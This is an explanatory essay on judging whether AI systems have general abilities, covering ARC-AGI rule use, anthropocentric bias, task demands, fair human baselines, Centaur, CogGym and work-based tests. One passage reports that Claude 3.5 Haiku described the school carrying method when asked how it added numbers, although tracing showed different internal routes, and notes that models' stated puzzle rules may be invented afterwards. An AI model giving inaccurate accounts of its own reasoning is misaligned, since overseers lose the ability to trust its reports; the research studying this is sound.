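Beger and colleagues report that 91% of people's correct answers used the intended rule, compared with 70 to 80% of the models'. But the figure for people leaves out the 19% of their correct answers for which the rule was missing or too unclear to judge. If none of those answers used the intended rule, the share would be 74%, which is within the models' range. That is surely too low, because someone who doesn't bother to describe their rule clearly may still know what it was. People probably used the intended rules more often than the models, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

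Some of the unintended rules relied on the digits. In the puzzle about top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the objects by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. In another puzzle, Claude had to find the lowest shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. It picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which happened to be right. People never saw the colour numbers, so they could not have used them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts.

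A stated rule may also differ from the method that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues found that more than 90% of the models' grids matched the stated rules. This is good evidence that the models used those rules, but they could still have invented them afterwards. The methods also seem unstable. When each model tried a sample of the puzzles three times, its stated rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of them.

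To test how much the digits mattered, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as ? and & in the original ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that training on puzzles written with digits had made the model depend on them. The symbols might simply be harder to read, but GPT-4's scores on the digit matrices had barely changed when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols. If Beger and colleagues are right, some, but not most, of GPT-5.2's success depended on the digits.

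Models can also reach the same answers as people for different reasons in tasks other than puzzles. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., 2025) compared human experts' ratings of the reliability of news sources with those of three models, which were given no definition of reliability. The models and the experts gave similar ratings but used different criteria. The difference may not matter for the sources in the study, but it could for others. Suppose a model judged mainly by tone. It would do well as long as unreliable sites were shrill, but would fail on false stories written in sober prose. An expert who checked whether a site corrects its errors might still recognize that it was unreliable.

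### When an unintended method counts against an ability

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether pupils can tell which numbers are divisible by 9, and expects them to divide. Ben has memorised the multiples of 9 up to 900. Ruth adds up the digits and checks whether the sum is divisible by 9. Neither uses the method the teacher intended, but Ruth has the ability the teacher is testing for, because her method works for numbers of any length. Ben can't answer for 9,009, because he hasn't memorised multiples that high.

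An unintended method counts against an ability to the extent that it fails on tasks the ability should cover. The main test is whether success transfers to altered tasks. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applies this test to GPT-4 and other models of the time, on the grounds that a general procedure should work about as well on altered versions of a task as on the original, while a narrow one should not. The models did worse on the altered versions but still beat chance on most of them, which places their methods somewhere between narrow and general.

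By this standard, some of the rules that Beger and colleagues classed as unintended look good. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether the empty space next to a cell was connected to the edge of the grid. Its rule mentioned particular colours, but the idea works for closed shapes of any size. It would fail on a box with a small gap, though people might disagree about that case too. Claude's rule for finding the lowest shape is much worse, because it would fail on a slightly different stack. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider unintended rules incorrect. The share of such rules probably overstates how often the models lacked a general method.

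They also want models to use human concepts because people need to understand a model's explanations to work with it. This is a good reason to prefer such methods, but it doesn't bear on whether a model has the ability. A model can reach the right answers and explain them badly, as a doctor can with diagnoses.

A transfer test is fair only if the altered task requires the same ability and adds no new difficulty. Webb and colleagues argued that the altered alphabets were unfair because they required counting. Lewis and Mitchell gave the altered problems to people as well. This check is useful but not sufficient, because a change that does not affect people's performance may still hinder a machine for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

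How far the test should depart from the original depends on the claim. Ruth's method fails in base eight, where 11 means nine and the digits add up to 2. That failure would refute the claim that she can recognise multiples of nine in any notation, but not the claim that she can do so in ordinary notation. The claim that a system has general intelligence is much broader, so success on one altered alphabet is only weak evidence for it. Success on many different alterations would be much stronger evidence, provided nobody had published them beforehand. If each alteration made half of all narrow methods fail, independently of the others, fewer than one narrow method in 1,000 would work on all of ten alterations.

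## Wrong answers that do not show a missing ability

A model that fails analogy problems when the alphabet is altered may be bad at analogies, or the altered problems may require something else that the model does badly. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone argues that researchers have to settle which explanation is right before they treat a failure as evidence of a missing ability, because a machine may have an ability that the test conditions keep it from showing.

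Developmental psychologists often face this problem. Babies who drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall may know nothing about gravity, or they may just have clumsy hands. When researchers showed babies some objects resting on a surface and others floating in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

Sometimes the failure persists after a possible obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees who live with people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

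### Strange mistakes in machine vision

Firestone's main examples are networks that label pictures. A change too small for people to notice can make a network give a picture a completely different label. People's eyes lose fine detail, while a network receives the exact contents of the file. That difference in input may explain the result, which some researchers took as evidence that machines process images in an utterly different way. One group therefore looked for changes that would still fool networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. To make the networks label a cat as a dog, the group had to give the cat features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture only briefly classified it as a dog.

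In another case, networks labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls, with high confidence, as a crossword puzzle. A person would call it a pattern, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Firestone and a co-author had people choose between "crossword puzzle" and random labels from the list, such as "bagel". People chose the networks' label more often than chance would predict. This suggests the label was not arbitrary, although people had far fewer labels to choose from.

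Test materials can also favour humans or machines. In one comparison, researchers used small patches of photographs chosen to suit people. People could recognise an aeroplane from such a patch, but their accuracy fell sharply if the patch got slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested that they did not rely on distinct features as people do. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested networks on patches chosen to suit them instead, and their accuracy fell just as sharply as people's had.

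One of Firestone's examples is less convincing. When a picture shows a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, most networks label it an elephant, but networks trained on pictures in which texture didn't indicate the right answer label it a cat. Firestone infers that networks could use shape but had never needed to. However, the new training produced different networks, so the result shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but not that the original ones already could.

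Firestone also describes a failure that he thinks is real. Nine networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. The task had only two labels and simple images, and even ducklings can do something similar. Funke and colleagues found a way for a network to solve such problems, but Firestone describes it as inefficient brute force. The networks' weakness is therefore that they learn inefficiently. This matters a great deal if general intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet holds, but less if it is what a system can do after training.

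### Nested sentences

A sentence that begins "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds" has to continue with "are", because the verb agrees with "keys", not "man" or "cabinet". Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition consider the ability to put clauses inside clauses central to human language. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, handled short nested clauses almost perfectly. When they added three words, such as "near the cabinet", the model did worse than chance. They concluded that models of this type are fundamentally limited.

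In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes how Andrew Lampinen challenged this comparison. The people in the experiments had received instructions, examples and feedback, but the models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen gave another model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each test, and it did better than people even in the hardest conditions. He also found that people had performed near chance on the first few difficult sentences, even after their training.

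Chinchilla was much larger than GPT-2-XL, which might explain part of the improvement. But GPT-3, which was larger still, had failed to beat chance without examples. A few example sentences could hardly teach a model English grammar. They more likely indicate what kind of text to continue, since a sentence on its own might come from a textbook or a careless website comment. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, add that Chinchilla also did well on sentences more deeply nested than any people had been tested on.

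### Extra demands that hide an ability

Turning a sum into a story about apples makes it harder for a child who reads badly, even though the arithmetic is the same. Psychologists call such an extra difficulty a task demand. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) predicted that these demands would hinder weak models more than strong ones, just as they hinder young children more than older ones.

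They tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion adjustable values. These models had learned only to predict text, with no further training to follow instructions. Hu and Frank measured each of four abilities in two ways, one more demanding than the other:

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Evidence that the gap shrinks as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing digit matrices | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | p = 0.009 |
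| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Not significant |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Respond to a question about which word comes next | Measure the probability of the word directly | p = 0.005 |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Respond to a question about which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | p = 0.046 |

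In one problem with a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Asked for the price of the coat, many people answer $3, but the right answer is $1.50. The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if model size made no difference to the gap. The result for grammar is borderline, especially since Hu and Frank ran four such tests.

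They also tested one model at ten points during its training. Its ability to complete digit matrices and predict words showed up earlier with the less demanding methods than with the more demanding ones.

Guessing could explain some of these results. A model that knows nothing about the coat problem will choose the right answer from two options about half the time, but it will almost never write that answer without being given the options. A weak model can therefore score much higher when given options, even if it has no hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because both versions offer two options. Models still generally scored better on the less demanding version, which is good evidence that the direct question failed to measure some of what they had learned.

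Earlier results for GPT-3 fit this explanation. When researchers asked it whether individual sentences were grammatical, its accuracy was low and it answered "yes" too often. Another group tested language models on the same sentences in pairs, comparing the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. According to Millière, the models were perfect or nearly perfect on most constructions. The exception was sentences with a clause nested in the middle, and people were also near chance on those.

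Evelina Leivada and Vittoria Dentella object that this comparison is unfair because nobody can read such probabilities from a person's mind. They also say that people judge a sentence right or wrong by itself, not relative to another. Millière replies that the probabilities still show whether a model is sensitive to grammar. He is right, but a model whose probabilities reflect a mistake it can't report would be a bad proofreader. Comparing probabilities is better evidence of what a model has learned about grammar, while asking it to judge sentences is better evidence of whether it can use that knowledge.

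### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

Anthropocentric bias is concluding that a machine lacks an ability because it does not show that ability in the way humans do, or under the same conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms. *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability, and overlooking incidental causes of the failure. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is accepting that a machine succeeds but dismissing its method because people use a different one.

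Extra task demands or too little computation can cause wrong answers even when a system has the ability being tested. Researchers built an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step many times before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

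One mechanism in a network can also interfere with another. Some networks learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They had developed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier still caused mistakes on new sums until further training removed those answers. The mistakes did not show that the networks lacked a general method, though the networks were unreliable at these sums until the interference was gone.

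Millière and Rathkopf reject mechanistic chauvinism, arguing that a method shows real ability if it works on new cases, as Ruth's did for multiples of nine, whether or not people use it. They anticipate the objection that researchers have to use human thought as the standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They agree that researchers must start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. If the definition of an ability included the workings of the brain, no machine could have it, and no experiment would be relevant.

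### Whether any failure can be excused

The main objection to this approach is that it lets a model's defenders excuse any failure. They can blame the wording of the question, then the lack of examples, then the time limit. If they can always find another excuse, no result can count against the model.

An excuse is testable if it predicts something that a missing ability would not. Suppose a model answers questions about long contracts badly, and its defender says it can interpret contracts but loses track of long documents. If so, the model should do well when given only the relevant pages. It should also struggle with easy tasks on equally long documents, such as finding a date in a cookbook. Models that handle long documents better should show a smaller gap between their performance on the full contract and on the relevant pages. If the model still misreads the contract when given only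 the two relevant pages, the excuse is wrong.

The help must not do the work the test is supposed to measure. If the tester picks out the one sentence that settles the question, the model has little left to interpret. Researchers can check for this by giving the same help to systems that clearly lack the ability. If those systems also start to succeed, the help did too much of the task.

Hu and Frank's explanation passes the test fairly well, because they predicted a specific pattern and found it for three of four abilities. The evidence for the counting explanation of the altered-alphabet results is more mixed. GPT-4 improved when it could run code, but models also failed on problems that, according to Lewis and Mitchell, required no counting. Millière and Rathkopf find the explanation plausible, since people can look back at the alphabet and so may not find the counting hard.

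An extra demand mainly weakens the evidence from failure. Suppose, as before, that 90% of systems with an ability and 10% of those without it pass a clean test. If an added difficulty makes half of the would-be passers in each group fail, the pass rates drop to 45% and 5%, so a pass still has a likelihood ratio of 9. But the failure rates rise to 55% and 95%. Someone who gave a system a 20% chance of having the ability should lower that estimate to 13% after a failure, instead of 3% on the clean test. Contamination has roughly the opposite effect, weakening the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure.

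Such excuses cannot settle whether a model has general intelligence. A model can know grammar and still misunderstand an unclear question, but understanding unclear questions is part of coping with unfamiliar tasks. If an expert has to find the right prompt for each new kind of problem, the expert is doing some of the adapting. The model may have each separate ability and still lack some of what general intelligence requires.

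### Comparing machines with an idealised human

People may excuse mistakes in humans that they would not excuse in machines. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, says that researchers have examined machine performance sceptically but have given human performance very little such scrutiny. He calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a critic might imagine an alert expert working in good conditions, when the person the machine is actually compared with may be a bored student who misread the instructions.

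An answer key can have the same effect. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, mostly about social situations, morality and humour. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below chance. The official answer labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A model that agreed with most people would have been marked wrong. This problem is worst for questions of judgment, and is no reason to distrust the answer key of an arithmetic test.

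### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to take account of at least seven conditions:

| Condition | Unfair comparison | Fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | People get a briefing and the model gets a bare question | Both get the same explanation of the task |
| Practice | Only people get examples and feedback | Both get similar examples and feedback |
| Time | People have one minute and the model reasons at length | Testers try several time limits for both |
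| Tools | The model can run code and people have no paper | Both have comparable tools, or neither has any |
| Attempts | The model's best of ten answers competes with a person's first | Both get the same number of attempts |
| Motivation | People get a flat fee and rush, or the model refuses to answer | Testers pay people for correct answers and count refusals separately |
| People | Random volunteers represent professionals | Testers recruit the kind of people the claim is about |

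The number of attempts allowed can greatly affect whether a model solves a problem. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Counting any success in ten attempts is fair if answers are easy to check, as with a combination lock, but not if someone has to act on the first answer.

Testing people and machines under identical conditions is not always fair. Firestone points out that psychologists don't pay rats in dollars. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm can do many trials without getting tired. If people have to answer 1,000 questions in one sitting, their later mistakes may show only that they need a break. Testers who want to know what people can do should spread the questions over several days, even though the machine doesn't need this.

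The right test conditions also depend on the claim being tested. If an employer wants to know whether a model can replace a translator, the translator should have a dictionary and a normal amount of time. If a psychologist wants to know whether a model and a person have similar working memories, neither should be able to take notes.

### What testers report about the people

Readers often can't tell whether a human baseline meets these conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks in which a model answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 included no human results, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one report stated a time limit for the people, and only one gave the screen resolution. Many of the tests may have been careful, but other researchers can't check or repeat them.

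Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They showed people 960 pictures with questions, either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as people wanted, and showed the question either before the picture or only after it. In the online tests with two possible answers, people were right 66.9% of the time when they saw the picture briefly and the question afterwards, and 81% of the time when they saw the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition, but only 6 did in the second.

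Even the better human score understates what people can do. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, people in this study scored at most 60.6%, though the benchmark's own report gives a human score of 98.95%. The two figures come from different sets of questions and answer formats, but screen size may well explain much of the gap. In one case, 13 of 14 models of the same general type answered correctly, while no more than two of the five people in any condition did. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see, and they recommend letting people zoom in or stating that the screen limited their score.

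*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, would make such problems easier to spot. For human baselines, it asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to explain any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and provide another point of comparison, such as expert judgment.

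## Comparing patterns of response and internal processes

Two pupils can both score 70% on an arithmetic test but miss different questions, and even pupils who miss the same questions may have used different methods. The same is true of a person and a machine with equal scores, however fair the test conditions. To find out how alike they are, researchers can also compare their mistakes and response times, or look at what goes on inside them.

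Ying and colleagues organise these comparisons with a framework that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr held that we can explain any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is what problem the system solves and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods. The algorithmic level is how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding digits from right to left and carrying. The implementational level is the system's physical machinery, which could be gears, transistors or neurons.

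Equal scores show only that two systems solve a problem about equally well. Mistakes and response times are indirect evidence of the steps each system uses. A pupil who says that 36 + 59 is 85 has probably forgotten to carry the 1, and one who counts on her fingers will take longer over 8 + 7 than over 8 + 2. But different methods can produce the same mistakes and response times.

### Answering as people do

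Ying and colleagues call a system human-like if its answers, mistakes and uncertainty resemble people's, whatever happens inside it. They recommend that benchmarks of human-likeness base their answer keys on a large enough sample of people. Because people disagree, they also recommend comparing whole distributions of answers. Suppose 60% of people think a lie is permissible and 40% don't. A model that always answers "permissible" agrees with the majority but doesn't reproduce the 60/40 split.

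They also want benchmarks to record how sure people are and to use more realistic tasks. In their own study, people rated each answer on a scale and then separately rated their confidence, because a rating of 50 could mean "moderately supportive" or "no idea". They don't extend this advice to tasks such as proving theorems, where copying human mistakes could be counterproductive.

CogGym, a project that includes Ying, applies several of these ideas on a large scale. For *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 experiments from 100 published papers on commonsense reasoning, including how people assign blame, infer what others believe and predict how objects will move. AI agents converted each experiment into a common format, and researchers checked the result against the original. The team then gave the experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 and ran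 each question ten times. They did not compare response times.

The main measure is R², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. A second measure, divergence, ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means the distributions of answers are identical.

| Material | Best model's R² | Human reference R² | Best model's divergence | Human reference divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
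| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Larger models matched people better, but the fit improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding. Repeated answers to the same question also varied far less in models than in people. To measure divergence, the researchers therefore asked each model to state a distribution of answers. This tests how well a model can describe variation in answers rather than how much its own answers vary.

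Wu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, against 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so noisy data are not the main cause. Better reasoning by the model does not seem to explain the gap either. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but it did not fit the human data significantly better on experiments it came closer to recognising.

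The human reference measures how well the average of one group of people predicts the average of another. A single person's answers are much less predictable. If 40 people took part in an experiment with a reference of 0.93, the standard formula for reliability implies that a typical participant's answers would have an R² of only about 0.4 with the group average. The best models may therefore be closer to the average answer than most individuals are. They still score below 0.93, however, which means that people's answers share patterns that the models miss.

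### A model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur specifically to respond as people do. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. A transcript of a gambling task, for example, gives the instructions and then records which key the participant pressed in each round and how many points it earned. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from everything before it in the transcript. They left the original network unchanged and trained only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size.

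They scored Centaur's predictions by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it had given to the choices people actually made. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that gives two options equal chances scores 0.69. Lower is better, but scores can be compared only within a row of this table, since the tasks differ.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
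| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. The improvement was modest, but Centaur did better in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialised models, because researchers usually fit them to each participant separately, and here they used one set of parameter values for everyone.

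Binz and colleagues also examined response times. People take longer to choose when they are less certain, a pattern known as Hick's law. The researchers measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options, and used this to predict nearly 4 million response times. The analysis accounted for 87% of the variance with Centaur's probabilities, 75% with Llama's and 77% with those of the specialised models.

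Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this adds little, because the spread is just another summary of the choice probabilities Centaur learned from people. Centaur's computing time depends on its hardware and workload, not on how hard a person would find the choice. They are right that this is not a match in process, but the result does show that Centaur estimates people's uncertainty well.

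### Predicting a person and acting like one

Suppose someone in a gambling task picks the left option 55 times and then the right option 45 times. Given the person's previous choice each time, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the rule generates the whole sequence from its own previous choices, it never switches.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this distinction to test Centaur. They had it play three tasks using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one, the better of two options became the worse one after 50 rounds. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the old option to the end. Llama was worse at predicting choices but adapted more normally. The standard for this task was a simulated learner, not real people. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which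 was not in its training, Centaur made many more mistakes than people, sometimes sticking to old rules and sometimes abandoning correct ones.

Binz and colleagues had also simulated the remaining task. They found that Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 on average, against 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more when more rounds remained, and that its choices did not improve as people's do. The groups used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement, since a player can earn an average number of points without learning as people learn.

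In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text given to Centaur in four tasks. Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models in all four, both when they removed the instructions and when they replaced them with an order always to answer J. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

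The result with the false order is weak evidence for this. The transcripts showed participants pressing other keys, so a good predictor should have ignored the order. It is more damaging that Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when it saw only the sequence of earlier choices. Xie and Zhu likewise report in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of its advantage comes from patterns in those sequences. These patterns can't explain all of the advantage, because Liu and Ding found that Centaur did best with the original text.

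Centaur also lacks some human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports critics' complaints that it can recall too many digits and react faster than humans can. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a reply, argues that the model leaves out the most basic constraints on human thought and was never severely tested. The missing limits are informative because psychologists use limits such as how many digits people can remember to infer how memory works.

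Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, go further and deny that Centaur does 160 different tasks. In their view it does only one, reading the beginning of a story about a participant and continuing it. They are right that predicting that a person will forget something is different from forgetting it. But if their argument is meant to show that Centaur lacks breadth, it fails, because the same reasoning would imply that someone who answers legal, medical and gardening questions by email does only one task, typing the next character.

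### How one model adds two numbers

Researchers can sometimes observe a model's internal steps directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified components of the model that respond to particular features of the numbers, and altered some of these components to check what they did.

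The model used parallel routes. One estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the sum is around 92 and ends in 5, it must be 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and learned to do it separately. For the same reason, the rules that models gave for coloured-grid puzzles may not have been the ones they used.

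People also misreport their reasoning. In an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931, participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and many then solved the problem within a minute. When he asked how they had thought of the solution, most of them didn't mention the hint. One, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging through trees.

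Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed this case in a 1977 review and described their own experiment. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None named position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Self-reports are therefore weak evidence about process. They are more reliable when the steps are visible, as when a person or a model writes out a long sum line by line.

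### From similar outputs to similar processes

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin use formal logic to show that a common argument about such models relies on the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The argument is that if a model works as people do, its outputs will resemble theirs, and since its outputs do resemble theirs, it works as people do. Similarly, although rain makes grass wet, wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have used a sprinkler.

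The argument is just as invalid when it relies on brain activity instead of outputs. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of 94 people doing one of the tasks. But Centaur's activity and the brain activity could correlate just because both respond to the same events in the task. Da Pelo and colleagues gave ordinary language models an example of activity in 14 brain regions and had them write predicted values with each choice. The researchers report that these values also matched human scans closely, although the models were only writing numbers.

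Guest and Martin are right that a match between a model's responses and people's doesn't prove that they share a process, but it can still be evidence. Centaur's match is weak evidence because its training rewarded it for predicting human choices. If 95% of systems that worked like people and 80% of systems that worked differently would match after such training, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. The evidence would be stronger if a system with no training on human choices made the same peculiar mistakes as people. If 60% of systems that worked like people would do this and only 5% of the others, the ratio would be 12.

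The inference would therefore be stronger if a model reproduced effects that its training had not included, especially surprising ones, and failed where people fail. It would also be stronger if the model's computation took longer on problems that take people longer. Researchers could also alter a component of the model and see whether this caused the mistakes they expected, as damage to a particular part of the brain causes particular mistakes in people.

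A model's match with people would also be stronger evidence of similar internal processes if systems known to work differently matched people less well. Da Pelo and colleagues ran a test along these lines on five general models, which could look up information about the rewards in one of Centaur's tasks. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But when the researchers removed information about the current round's reward, two of the models did little better than a coin toss, at 0.67 and 0.69. The near-match depended on information the researchers had supplied, so it is poor evidence that other models can do what Centaur does.

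They also conclude that Centaur lacks most of the mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people in this task, such as combining the chance of reaching each planet with the rewards there. They infer this mainly from the general design of such networks. But Claude learned its methods for addition without anyone designing them, and researchers found them only by examining its internal processes.

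In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add that a theory of the mind has to rule out some results. No serious theory allows memories to become more available as time passes, but Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one. This is a good objection to treating Centaur as an explanation of human thought, though it doesn't make Centaur's predictions less useful.

### Whether likeness matters for general intelligence

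A machine could fail all of these comparisons and still be able to do what people do. Functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960, holds that a state is a belief or a pain because of how it relates to inputs, behaviour and other mental states, not because of what it is made of. Different mechanisms can therefore produce the same state or ability, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both tell the time. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Functionalists have no reason to require neurons, but they can still care about internal organisation, and so can deny that Ned Block's enormous table of replies has a mind.

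One reply is that the mechanism matters because it determines how an ability extends to new cases. Claude's two routes work well for 36 + 59, where an estimate within 3% leaves only one number with the right last digit. For 36,482 + 59,317, an estimate within 3% leaves more than 500 numbers that end in 9. A system with only these two routes could get every two-digit sum right and fail at longer ones, while the school method works for numbers of any length. Someone could predict this failure from the mechanism but not from the perfect scores alone.

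This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but not to require human ones. An unexpected method can also work on new cases, as Ruth's did for multiples of nine. Human methods work across many unfamiliar tasks, so finding the same ones in a machine would be good evidence that it is general too, but finding different ones would not settle whether it is.

Similarity to people matters more when the task is about people. Someone judging whether a joke will offend a colleague needs to know how people react but doesn't have to react the same way. A poor match with human responses in CogGym can therefore mean different things. A model that wrongly disagrees with people about how an object will move lacks some knowledge of the physical world, but one that disagrees with them about who deserves blame may understand their view and hold a different one.

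## Performance in real work and research

Some definitions of general intelligence are based on work, because a machine could do people's jobs even if it thought quite differently from them. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" because he thought a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do most of what people do for pay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes this test as more demanding than earning a degree at a human university. The jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a machine would need a body for some of them. He also wanted a single system that people could train for any job, not a separate machine for each.

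OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" and doesn't require a system to learn new jobs. The work this covers also depends on the economy. In 1800 most people worked on farms. A fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters could have outperformed them at most of that work without being generally intelligent.

A list of specific tasks avoids this problem. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of that year. They say that ordinary adults might manage four of the tasks, two require an expert, and four would push the limits of the most proficient people. If the list follows that order, the first four are following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing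 short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything, and learning a new video game. The expert tasks are writing legal briefs and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematicians' proofs into a form a computer can check.

Most adults could do the tasks about the film and the novel, and probably the one about the video game. They could not write the obituaries, because Marcus and Brundage later specified that these must match the quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*. To reach eight tasks, a machine must do at least two of the four hardest, and it is doubtful that any living person could reach eight. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if a machine were as generally intelligent as an ordinary adult. The list also omits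 physical tasks that most adults can do, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results:

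chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

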